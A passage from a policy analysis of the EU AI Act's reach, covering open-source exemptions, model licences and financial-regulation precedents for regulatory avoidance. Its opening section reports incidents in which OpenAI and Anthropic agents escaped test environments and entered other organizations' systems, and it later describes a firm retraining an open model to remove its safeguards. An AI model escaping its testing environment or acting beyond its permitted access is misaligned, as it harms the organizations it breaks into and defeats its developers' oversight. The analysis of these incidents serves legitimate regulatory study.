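OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk records that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response.

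On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company broke the Act.

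The legal dispute is about whether the Act applied. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service when it escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has operations around the world, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

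Scannell's argument fits the wording of the Act better. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and neither company supplied its agents to the organizations the agents entered. Article 2(1) also contains no general test of effects on the EU market. Point (c) comes closest, but the victim of a break-in is not using the agent's output in any ordinary sense.

The Commission has better arguments than the one its official gave. Article 2(8) exempts testing only *before* a model is on the market or in service, so it would not cover tests of a model that a company already sold in the EU. The provider of such a model must manage its systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", as the Commission told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. This argument is weaker for part of the OpenAI incident. According to OpenAI's technical report,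 quoted by Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, a research model that the company used only internally had the "broadest confirmed role".

The Commission could use Pistillo's argument to ask whether OpenAI's staff in the EU were already using that model in their work. If they were, the model might count as in service rather than under test. Only OpenAI has the facts needed to answer this, which is an example of the information gap that Kwon and Casper describe.

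The Commission also considers a provider's duties to begin when a model's main training run starts. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, Stanciuc reports. That reasoning works well if the company later releases the model, since it must then answer for how it managed the risks during development. But under Recital 97, the duties apply once the model is on the market, so a developer might escape them by shelving a model after an accident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised a related concern with Soares, that a provider can say it has shut one model down and moved to another.

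The Commission could also cite the rule on real-world testing, because an agent that has reached other organizations' computers is no longer in a laboratory. But an accidental escape does not easily fit the Act's definition of such testing, which is a deliberate, temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose.

The Commission already seems to regard some testing incidents as reportable. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier incident, in May, when models also left a test environment. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to report cyber incidents and to reassess risks after serious ones. Signing will make it harder for them to argue that they did not expect oversight of their tests, but a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act.

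Timing and remedies could limit an investigation even if the Act applies. Both sets of incidents were public by 1 August, and the Commission could not impose fines under these rules until 2 August, so the companies may contest any fine for earlier conduct. The Commission's other strong powers, which are to restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled, have no effect on a model that nobody sells.

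A clear amendment would be better than a strained reading of "put into service". The Act could require anyone who provides a systemic-risk model in the EU to report serious incidents involving its other models, including unreleased ones. That would leave ordinary research alone and put the duty on companies that already deal with the Commission.

### Systems run abroad

Tessel, the invented Toronto company, could run its applicant-ranking system entirely in Canada and send the rankings to a university in Spain. The Act would still apply to Tessel, because under Article 2(1)(c) it is enough that the university uses the output.

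Recital 22 gives preventing circumvention of the Act as one purpose of point (c). In its example, a company in the EU hires a company abroad to do work involving a high-risk AI system. The foreign company receives data from the EU, runs the system and returns the results, although nobody has marketed the system in the EU. Without point (c), any EU organization could avoid the Act by sending its data out of the EU and getting a decision back.

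The recital covers output that is *intended* for use in the EU, while the article requires only that somebody uses it there. Suppose Tessel ranks applicants for a Canadian university, which forwards the list to a partner in Valencia without telling Tessel. Read literally, the article covers Tessel, but the recital does not. The recital's version is fairer, because a company can't prepare for a place's laws if it doesn't know its output is going there. But a company might avoid asking where its customers send the results to stay outside the rules, so a regulator should treat obvious signs, such as applications written in Spanish, as evidence of intent.

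A harder case is Tessel's employee in Toronto, who turns the rankings into recommendations in her own name. Whether this works should depend on what she contributes:

- If she copies the ranking into an email, the university is using the system's output, whoever signs the message.
- If she reads the application, interviews the applicant and consults the ranking as one source among several, the recommendation is mostly her own. Tessel then has a reasonable argument that the university is using her judgment.
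- If she reads each application quickly and nearly always agrees with the system, the Act gives no clear answer. The definition of an AI system's output includes "recommendations", but no provision specifies how much a person must change before a recommendation becomes hers.

The purpose of Recital 22 favours coverage in the doubtful case. The test under Colorado's new law would be whether the ranking affected the outcome, and an EU court could sensibly adopt a similar one.

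If Tessel's argument succeeded, the university would probably not be a deployer, because it would not be using an AI system under its own authority. Nobody would then have a duty under the Act to tell applicants that software had ranked them. The university would still have duties under data protection law, including for the data it sends abroad.

Article 2(4) of the Act exempts foreign public authorities and international organizations when they use AI under agreements for law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, as long as they provide adequate safeguards for people's rights. The article doesn't mention private contractors working for these authorities, but under Recital 22 the exemption may, where relevant, cover organizations to which the foreign country has given specific tasks in support of this cooperation. A contractor would have to show that it has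 such a task to claim the exemption.

### Makers that exclude the EU market

If a company wants to keep its model out of the EU but does not make this clear, it can become the model's provider there when someone else sells a system built on the model. Suppose an American company licenses a model to a firm in Lisbon without clearly excluding the EU, and the firm builds the model into a system it sells in Portugal. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the model then counts as placed on the EU market, and the American company is its provider.

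But the guidelines treat the Lisbon firm as the model's provider if it integrates the model even though the American company has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU. The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model in the EU, including its integration into systems meant for the EU market.

This result is severe for the Lisbon firm, which becomes the provider without doing any training, while the one-third test spares most companies that retrain a model. The firm must document how another company built the model and, if the model has systemic risk, must also evaluate it and reduce its risks. It may be unable to meet these duties without the maker's help, and a maker that has told the firm not to use the model in the EU has little reason to help.

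The rule still makes sense, because a company that has really left the EU should not take on duties there when a customer ignores its terms, and someone must be responsible for the model once people in the EU are using it. Its most useful effect may be that it discourages the Lisbon firm from using the model at all.

The weak point is that an exclusion can exist only on paper. The American company could forbid EU use in its licence but knowingly collect fees from firms that sell there, keeping the revenue while its customers take on the duties. The guidelines require a clear and unequivocal exclusion, which should prevent this if the Commission looks at conduct as well as wording. Payments from EU customers, technical support for them or documentation written for the EU market would each suggest that the exclusion was not genuine.

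Meta's licence terms for Llama 3.2, a family of models released in 2024, only partly excluded the EU. People and companies based there got no rights to the versions that process images, but people there could use products that others had built with those versions. An American firm could sell such a product in France without breaching this restriction. Under the later guidelines, these terms would probably not count as excluding the EU market, so Meta would remain the models' provider. Press reports at the time linked Meta's decision mainly to data protection law, so it is not evidence that Meta was trying to avoid the AI Act.

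## Releasing a model openly

A developer can limit its duties under the EU AI Act by keeping a model in-house. Publishing the model for anyone to download can also limit them, because the Act partly exempts free and open-source AI.

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computers. The licence determines whether they may also use the model commercially, change it or pass it on. A free and open-source licence lets everyone do all of this, and usually requires only credit or the same terms on later copies. Many models have open weights but a more restrictive licence, and the Act's exemptions do not cover them. A developer can release a model in either way without publishing its training data.

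### The exemption for systems

Article 2(12), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, systems that fall under the Act's bans, or systems subject to transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots and image generators.

This leaves very little to exempt. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, points out that the remaining systems, such as spam filters, pose minimal risk and the Act imposes no duties for them anyway. The exemption also depends on use, so it no longer applies if, for example, a university turns open-source timetabling software into a tool for ranking applicants.

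Article 2(12) may still matter when a provider decides that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's high-risk list, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must normally document that decision. Read literally, Article 2(12) removes this duty for systems released openly, so an authority that doubted the decision might have no written reasons to examine.

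### The exemption for general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A set of downloadable weights is therefore usually not an AI system, and its developer must rely on a separate exemption in Article 53(2). The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 53* and the related articles on representatives and systemic risk.

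| Provider's duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
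| Evaluating and reducing systemic risk, reporting serious incidents, securing the model | Only if it has systemic risk | No | Yes |

The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data behind them. *Recital 102* justifies waiving the documentation because open-source models already provide "high levels of transparency" if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. But the waived documentation also covers how the developer tested the model and how much computing power and energy it used, none of which the developer has to publish to qualify for the exemption.

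An exempt developer does not have to document its model's compute, and this is the most important omission because a model loses the exemption if its compute puts it above the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission can ask for the figure, and the developer must cooperate, but the Commission must first have a reason to ask.

### The EU representative

A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has completed the required paperwork, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Commission's AI Office.

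Article 54(6) exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from appointing a representative in the EU. A small laboratory in Seoul can therefore give its model away without paying for a representative. The laboratory still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, but if it publishes neither, nobody in the EU has to answer for the omission. The Commission would have to pursue a foreign company that may have no European office or revenue.

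### What the Commission requires

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set conditions on the licence, payment and published information. They also contain the one-third test for modified models.

The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* notes that the exemption does not apply if any of these rights is missing. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, bans redistribution, requires a further licence above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A qualifying licence may require credit, and it may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory.

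The developer must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. A model that is free for academics but not for businesses does not meet this condition, and neither does one available only on the developer's own website with advertisements. The developer may sell optional support or extra tools. It may also sell access through its own servers, provided that people can download and use the same model for free.

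Besides the weights and architecture, the developer must publish enough information for others to use the model. This includes the model's capabilities and limitations, the kinds of input and output it handles, and the technical means needed to build it into a system.

### Llama, Kimi and MiniMax

A model under the standard MIT licence, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, meets the licence conditions. Several better-known licences do not.

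| Model | Term in question | Meets the licence conditions? | When a provider's duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta, April 2025) | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | No | By August 2027 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, July 2025) | Large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K2" | Probably | By August 2027 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | Larger hosting businesses need a separate agreement | No | From release |
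| MiniMax M2.7 (MiniMax, 2026) | Commercial use needs written permission | No | From release |

The dates differ because providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have two more years to comply.

Llama 4 does not qualify for the open-source exemption because its licence includes a user limit, which is almost exactly the Commission's example of a disqualifying term. Like Llama 3.2's licence, it also withholds rights to image-processing models from people and companies based in the EU. The exemption is meant to help the European economy, so it could hardly cover a licence that European companies cannot use.

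Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, based the K2 licence on the MIT licence but added a condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. The guidelines allow a licence to require credit, but not to impose restrictions that depend on the number of users. The K2 licence probably meets the guidelines, since even the largest company needs no permission and pays nothing. The condition is hard to apply, though. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a post to the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, Duan (2025) asks whether the condition covers someone who uses Kimi K2 only to clean the data for training another model.

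Moonshot went further with K3, requiring a company that sells access to models as a service to get a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates together earned more than $20 million over twelve months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). These terms impose both a size limit and a separate commercial licence, so K3 is not exempt, and Moonshot must provide the full documentation and have an EU representative.

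K3 might not qualify even if it had the MIT licence, because it may have systemic risk. K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. If K3 uses the same proportion of its 2.8 trillion, it would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 19 trillion tokens of training, not far above the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot reported for K2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* shows that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size and also has a custom licence.

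### Open-washing

"Open-washing" means claiming to be open without being open in substance. Yew and colleagues count restrictive licences, sign-up forms, and withholding documentation or parts of the technology as open-washing. When they wrote, the Act did not define a free and open-source licence, and a developer could exploit that gap. The Commission's guidelines, which came out a month after they presented their paper, have since ruled out most restrictive licences.

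The label alone therefore has little legal value. MiniMax describes its licence for M2.7 as "MIT-style" even though, unlike the MIT licence, it does not allow commercial use. That description does not qualify M2.7 for the exemption. Moonshot avoids the problem by calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source", as Willison notes.

The guidelines allow a developer to withhold most of what outsiders would need to reproduce a model, including the training data and code. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, criticizes the Act's interpretation of open source as narrow for AI. The Act requires a public summary of the training content, but a summary is not enough to retrain the model or check it for a particular bias.

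Yew and colleagues also predict that companies may publish models that are too expensive for most others to run. K3's weights are 1.56 terabytes, so a user would need about twenty chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. That alone does not make K3 an example of open-washing, because large models are expensive to run whatever their licence, and a small firm can rent access from a host instead.

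### One model, four companies

Heron, a fictional American laboratory, trains a language model with 4×10^24 FLOP and releases it under the MIT licence with all the required information. Marlow, a firm in Rotterdam, retrains the model with 10^22 FLOP so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and publishes the new version. Quay, a hosting company in Dublin, sells access to Marlow's version. A furniture shop in Lyon uses that version to build an assistant for its website.

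| Company | Duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Heron | Copyright policy, training summary, cooperation with the Commission |
| Marlow | None, because it used only 0.25% of the original compute, far below one third |
| Quay | None if it only serves the model; transparency duties if it adds its own chat page |
| The shop | Must make sure that customers know they are dealing with AI |

Nobody has to test Marlow's version for harm or describe the data Marlow added. Nobody has to give the shop documentation on either version, or warn it if a serious fault is found. The Act requires distributors of high-risk *systems* to make some checks on what they pass on, but it has no equivalent requirement for a company that distributes a *model*. Heron could do some of this work if it knew what Marlow had done, but an open-source licence does not require Marlow to tell it.

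If the shop instead uses the model to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and will need information about the model's training once the duties for such providers begin in December 2027. Article 53(2) exempts Heron from preparing this information for the shop, but Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on such information and has no exemption for open-source general-purpose models. Read literally, Article 25(4) would require Heron to have a written agreement with every company that built its model into a high-risk system, including companies it had never heard of. The Act does not explain how the two provisions fit together. In practice, the shop should choose a model whose developer has voluntarily published good documentation.

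The position improves somewhat if Heron's model has systemic risk, because Heron then has every duty of a provider, including assessing and reducing the model's risks. The Commission's guidelines treat those who make large changes to a model as providers, partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how those changes will affect the risk. This implies that Heron should consider the changes it can foresee, such as the removal of safeguards, which is common with open models. But Marlow, which makes the change, still has no duties.

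A small amendment could require any business that publishes a modified model to name the original, describe its changes and state whether it tested the modified version. Many developers already publish such notes voluntarily. The rule would not stop a firm from removing safeguards, but a company choosing a model would know that they had been removed.

### Open weights in California

SB 53 has no exemption for open-source models. It treats making a model available for others to use, modify or copy as deployment, so a frontier developer must publish its transparency report whether it sells access or gives the weights away. The law makes one allowance for open release, which is that a large developer's safety framework has to explain how it protects weights from theft only if they are unreleased.

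The compute threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If Heron trained an open model with 3×10^25 FLOP, it would have all the EU duties for systemic risk but none under SB 53. Above 10^26 operations, both laws would cover it. SB 53 would apply in the same way whichever licence Heron chose.

The two laws leave similar gaps further down the chain. Marlow and Quay would not be frontier developers in California, because neither used enough computing power of its own to train a frontier model. Heron would have to report critical safety incidents only after discovering them, and it cannot see what people do with its model on their own computers.

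### Outside scrutiny and irreversible release

Supporters of the exemptions argue that open models help research and competition and let outsiders check a developer's claims. Open models do have an advantage over those kept in-house, because a university with the weights can study how a model works internally or test it for bias without asking permission.

The evidence on competition is more mixed. When Moonshot published K3's weights, seven companies were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. Customers could choose who handled their data, but Willison found that most of the companies charged the same price as Moonshot.

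Critics reply that a developer cannot undo an open release. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a model it hosts, it can add safeguards or switch the model off. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market but cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

Moonshot seems to have taken this risk seriously with K3.1 Pro. The company says it reduced the model's hacking skills, and it reportedly cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). It published the weights in early November (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). Anyone with suitable data can now try to train the hacking skills back in.

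This is a strong argument for testing powerful models before release, but a weaker one against the Act's exemption. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. For other models, it waives the requirements to provide documentation and appoint a representative, neither of which would make a release reversible. The main danger is models wrongly placed below the threshold, for instance because distillation gave them advanced abilities with little compute. The Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk, but if it does so after release, the weights are already public.

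### Why developers publish their weights

There is good evidence that companies have commercial reasons to release models openly. TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The Price of Free"), a 2026 article on Chinese AI companies abroad, argues that Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are turning open-source licences into a way to charge for their models. Yew and colleagues describe other possible benefits, such as attracting researchers, getting free improvements from outsiders and making a rival's paid product less valuable. Universities and non-profit laboratories may publish models simply so that others can study them.

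None of this shows that companies release models openly to escape the AI Act, and Yew and colleagues document no such case. The incentive is also small, because a company would have to give away a model that may have cost millions to train to avoid some documentation and the cost of a representative. The most powerful models do not qualify for the exemption.

Moonshot's licences suggest that it was not trying to qualify for the open-source exemption. K2's terms, from July 2025, probably met the Commission's conditions. K3's more restrictive terms did not, and Moonshot published K3 on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission could begin to impose fines. A company trying to qualify would have made its licence less restrictive. Better evidence of avoision would be a developer that switched from a custom licence to a standard open-source one just before its duties began, with internal documents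 showing that the exemption was the reason.

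## What financial regulation shows about leaving a regulated category

There is little evidence that AI developers restructure to escape rules, partly because most of the rules are new. Financial firms have restructured to escape rules for decades, and regulators, courts and reporters have documented how. Their records help distinguish restructurings that made the financial system safer from those that only moved a risk to a company outside the rule.

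### The boundary problem

During the 2008 financial crisis, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that when regulation "actually bites", it tends to penalize firms inside the regulated sector compared with those just outside it, so business flows to the unregulated firms.

If safety rules add half a percentage point to the interest a bank must charge on a loan, a lender outside the rules can charge a quarter of a point less than the bank, win the customer and keep the other quarter as extra profit. This is legal, and the borrower is just as likely to default, but the loan now belongs to a company that bank supervisors don't watch.

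Firms have no reason to leave a regulated category if its rules cost them nothing, so some movement out is a sign that the rules have an effect. Goodhart expects critics to say that any boundary distorts competition and raises the cost of borrowing, and thinks they will be partly right. A regulator therefore has to ask how much business a boundary pushes out, and whether that business is as dangerous outside as it was inside.

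Business can move outside a rule's coverage in two ways. Customers may switch to a firm that the rule never covered, or a covered firm may change its form until it no longer meets the definition. The four cases below are mainly of the second kind, which is also the kind that AI rules encourage.

### Banks that were not "banks"

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 put companies that own banks under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and largely kept industrial and commercial firms out of banking. From 1970 the act treated an institution as a bank only if it both accepted demand deposits, which customers can withdraw whenever they like, and made commercial loans.

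An institution could stop being a bank under the act by giving up either activity. The conglomerate Gulf and Western bought a bank called Fidelity and had it give up commercial lending. The Federal Reserve accepted that Fidelity was no longer a bank under the act, so Gulf and Western could keep its other businesses. GAO recounts that a few other firms followed by having a bank give up its commercial loans or its demand deposits. People in the industry called the result a "nonbank bank".

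Bank holding companies later set up nonbank banks too, for a different reason. Federal law at the time restricted them from owning banks in more than one state. GAO's *Information on Nonbank Banks* found that they wanted to enter new geographic markets and to be in place if Congress lifted the restrictions.

The Federal Reserve tried to close the gap by interpreting "demand deposits" to include accounts that worked like ordinary chequing accounts, even though the bank kept a formal right to require notice before a withdrawal. In 1986, in *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corporation*, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its authority. The statute required a legal right to withdraw on demand, which these customers did not have, and only Congress could broaden the definition.

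Congress did so in the Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987. The new definition covers any bank with federal deposit insurance, as well as any institution that both accepts demand deposits and makes commercial loans (Arnold & Porter, 1996). This test worked better because a bank that gives up deposit insurance will lose most of its depositors, while an owner can sell off a loan portfolio in a few weeks. Congress let existing nonbank banks continue, with limits on their growth.

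It also left out industrial loan companies, which a few states, chiefly Utah, charter to take deposits and make loans. The owner of an insured industrial loan company is not covered by the Bank Holding Company Act if the loan company accepts no demand deposits, has no more than $100 million in assets, or has not changed hands since August 1987. A large retailer or manufacturer could therefore still own something very like a bank. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *A bank by any other name …* describes the controversy when Wal-Mart sought deposit insurance for an industrial loan company in Utah, a bid it later abandoned.

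GAO reported in 2005 that the assets of industrial loan companies had grown from $3.8 billion in 1987 to more than $140 billion in 2004. Much of that belonged to a few large groups, including the investment banks Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, so an exemption for a minor kind of lender had become useful to some of the country's largest financial companies.

It is hard to show that any of this made banking more dangerous. Nonbank banks and industrial loan companies had their own supervisors and usually had deposit insurance, so only their parents escaped supervision. Those parents could matter a great deal. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley both owned industrial loan companies, and both had to become bank holding companies in September 2008 to reassure their creditors. But their troubles came from their other business, which other rules might have covered. Congress repealed most of the limits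 on interstate banking in 1994, so banks that had used nonbank banks to get around those limits had avoided a rule that legislators soon stopped defending.

### Swaps without a guarantee

A swap is a contract to exchange payments, such as fixed interest for interest that follows the market. Swaps helped bring down several large institutions in 2008. The insurer AIG took on its swap risk through an overseas operation, and the US government committed more than $180 billion to prevent AIG's failure, though the government later recovered the money. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then required firms to report their swaps and to trade the most common ones on open platforms. The act covered activities abroad only if they had a "direct and significant" connection to American commerce.

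In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most American swaps, issued guidance that its rules covered a US bank's foreign affiliate if a US company guaranteed the affiliate's swaps. According to a Reuters investigation, *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015), nearly all of these affiliates' swaps at the time carried a promise that the parent in New York would pay if the affiliate could not.

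As Berkovitz (2020) recalls in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule*, the guidance counted any "formal arrangements" that supported the affiliate's ability to pay, and put substance before form. But Levinson reports that the banks relied on a footnote under which only "explicit" promises of support counted. The guidance therefore missed a parent that would probably rescue its affiliate but had not promised to.

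The banks asked clients to sign new contracts without the guarantee, and by mid-2014 the five largest had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts, by one derivatives lawyer's estimate. Madigan's *100% not guaranteed* describes a bank that removed the guarantees from swaps between its London affiliate and about twenty foreign dealers. Banks also moved some trades from New York to London.

In the data, US banks' monthly trading in the market where dealers swap euro interest rates with each other fell by nearly 90%, from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. The banks were trading as actively as before, but the data now counted their London affiliates as European firms. These figures measure where banks booked their swaps, and are not enough to establish whether the risk moved too.

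A lobby group for the banks told its members that removing a guarantee reduced the "perceived transmission of risk" to the United States and that regulators should encourage the practice. Bank executives also told Levinson that European trading platforms were turning US banks away to avoid American rules, so the banks would have lost much of the market if they had kept the guarantees.

The argument about risk is correct about contracts, because a client can't sue a parent that has promised nothing. It is less convincing about what a parent would do if a large London affiliate were about to fail and damage the group's reputation. Clients paid about the same for swaps with and without the guarantee, which suggests they still expected the parent to pay. The price is imperfect evidence, though, since JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign or find another bank, and a client in that position may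 accept a worse deal.

The CFTC asked the five banks for information in July 2014, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. Its chairman, Timothy Massad, then proposed a different test for margin, the collateral that each side of a swap sets aside in case the other fails to pay. The new test was whether the US parent included the affiliate in its consolidated financial statements. Massad explained in the 2015 *Statement of Chairman Timothy G. Massad on Cross Border Margin* that risk could return to the United States "even if the transaction is not guaranteed". Accounting rules require a bank to include the subsidiaries it controls in its accounts, so it can't avoid this test by deleting a guarantee from a contract.

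The CFTC (2016) adopted this test in its final margin rule. The rule covered only some swap dealers, since banking regulators set margin for the others, and it did not change the rest of the guidance. As the trade magazine Risk noted in *Double standards*, the same affiliate could be subject to the margin rules but not to the rules on trading and reporting. In October 2016, Massad backed a proposal to use the consolidation test more widely, including to decide which firms had to register as swap dealers.

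That proposal never became law, and in 2020 the CFTC moved in the opposite direction. Its new rule defined a guarantee as a right of recourse against the guarantor, which is narrower than the 2013 wording. The rule did cover companies run from the United States wherever they were incorporated, so incorporating abroad was not enough to escape it. It also created a category for large foreign subsidiaries that pose a significant risk, but excluded those whose parents the Federal Reserve supervises. Heath Tarbert, then the CFTC's chairman, defended this in *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Cross-Border Swap* as a focus on risks for which "no one but the CFTC is responsible".

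Berkovitz, who voted against the rule, pointed out that the CFTC expected "few, if any" companies to fall into the new category. He added that a group whose subsidiary was nearing the size limit could set up another subsidiary, because the test applied to each one separately. He also cited data showing that several US banks booked more than 10%, and in some cases close to 50%, of their swaps with other banks through foreign subsidiaries.

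Most of the risk therefore seems to have stayed with the American groups while their swaps moved outside the CFTC's trading rules. That risk is still under some supervision, because the Federal Reserve oversees these banks worldwide and the margin rules require collateral for many of the swaps. But the banks clearly escaped the requirement to trade in the open, which Congress had meant to lower prices and let new competitors in.

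### GE Capital, Zions and MetLife

The Dodd-Frank Act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of federal regulators. The council can designate a nonbank company for Federal Reserve supervision under stricter standards if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. It weighs ten factors, such as the company's debts, its links to other large firms and its reliance on short-term borrowing. It must review each designation every year.

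#### GE Capital

In 2013 the council designated GE Capital, the lending arm of the manufacturer General Electric (GE). GE Capital was the largest issuer in the United States of commercial paper, a kind of short-term IOU. A company that depends on these IOUs must keep finding new lenders to repay the old ones. If investors had lost confidence in GE Capital, it might have had to sell assets quickly, and the funds that held its commercial paper might have faced a run.

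GE began selling parts of the business in 2013 and announced in April 2015 that it would dispose of most of the rest. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) cancelled the designation in June 2016. The table uses the council's figures.

| Measure | End of 2012 | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
| Commercial paper, included above | $43 billion | $5 billion |
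| Share of the US commercial paper market | 3.3% | Below 0.1% |
| Deposits | $47 billion | $9 billion, none of it in the United States |
| Long-term debt | $269 billion | $159 billion |
| Outside institutions providing direct credit lines | 54 | None |

GE Capital had shed about $272 billion in assets, and its total assets had fallen by more than half. Other companies now owned the loans. The largest disposal made its consumer credit business an independent company, Synchrony Financial, and a Goldman Sachs bank took over GE Capital's remaining US deposits. But the danger the council had identified came from how one company funded these assets, and that funding had shrunk by 86%. By the end of 2015, no money market fund held any of GE Capital's commercial paper.

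Some of the risk moved to the parent, GE, which took over or guaranteed nearly all of GE Capital's debt and replaced its 54 outside credit lines with a single line from itself. GE had credit lines with 44 financial institutions, so those institutions were still indirectly exposed. The council reasoned that creditors would now lose money only if GE, an industrial company, was in trouble too. GE did run into trouble, disclosing in January 2018 that GE Capital would need to add about $15 billion to its reserves for old insurance policies. The disclosure hurt GE's shareholders but caused no panic in short-term lending, which somewhat supports the council's judgment.

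This is the best example in finance of a company leaving a regulated category by becoming less dangerous, but it is harder to say how much the rule contributed. GE gave four reasons for its sales, including the poor outlook for large lenders that relied on market funding, the good prices it could get, and a wish to concentrate on its industrial business. The designation was not one of the four. Yet GE had made clear that it wanted the designation removed, and the Federal Reserve postponed some requirements until 2018 while the company shrank, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. The prospect of stricter supervision probably added to the reasons GE already had for selling.

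The design of the test also mattered. To end its designation, GE Capital had to show that its failure would now do less harm. Moving its loans to a sister company or deleting a word from its contracts wouldn't have been enough, because the council looked at the whole business and could refuse to lift the designation.

#### Zions

Zions, a regional bank group based in Utah, changed its legal form and little else. The council had never designated it. But under another section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a large bank holding company that had accepted government money during the crisis stayed under the Federal Reserve's supervision even if it stopped being a holding company, unless the council agreed to let it leave. Lawyers nicknamed this the "Hotel California" provision.

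Zions asked to merge its holding company into its bank, which would leave the Federal Reserve no holding company to supervise. The council agreed in September 2018, and Zions completed the merger at the end of that month with the same loans, depositors and branches as before.

The merger neither reduced nor hid risk. The bank already made up almost the whole group, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, continued to oversee it. Congress had also freed bank holding companies of Zions's size from most of the stricter standards a few months earlier. The merger mainly removed a second supervisor of the same business. The provision served its purpose in this case because someone had to check whether this was true before the merger took effect.

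#### MetLife

The insurer MetLife, which the council designated in December 2014, got its designation removed by suing. In March 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, as its own guidance required, and had ignored what the designation would cost the company. The government appealed (Fortune, 2016) but dropped the appeal in January 2018.

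The ruling did not make MetLife any safer or riskier. MetLife had announced in January 2016 that it would separate much of its American life insurance business, partly because of the designation, so the designation may have changed the company even though the court overturned it. The law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *A Retooled General Electric* (2016), presents MetLife's lawsuit and GE's restructuring as alternative ways for a company to escape designation. They are very different for the public, because winning a lawsuit does not reduce the company's risk. A regulator with broad discretion can insist on real change, but a company may find it cheaper to challenge the regulator's reasoning in court than to sell half its business.

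### Interest on stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a constant value, usually one dollar. Its issuer takes customers' dollars and invests them in safe assets that earn interest, such as Treasury bills. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, bars issuers from paying holders interest or yield "solely in connection with the holding, use, or retention" of a stablecoin (quoted by Paul Hastings). Banks supported the ban because they feared that customers would move their deposits into stablecoins, leaving banks with less to lend.

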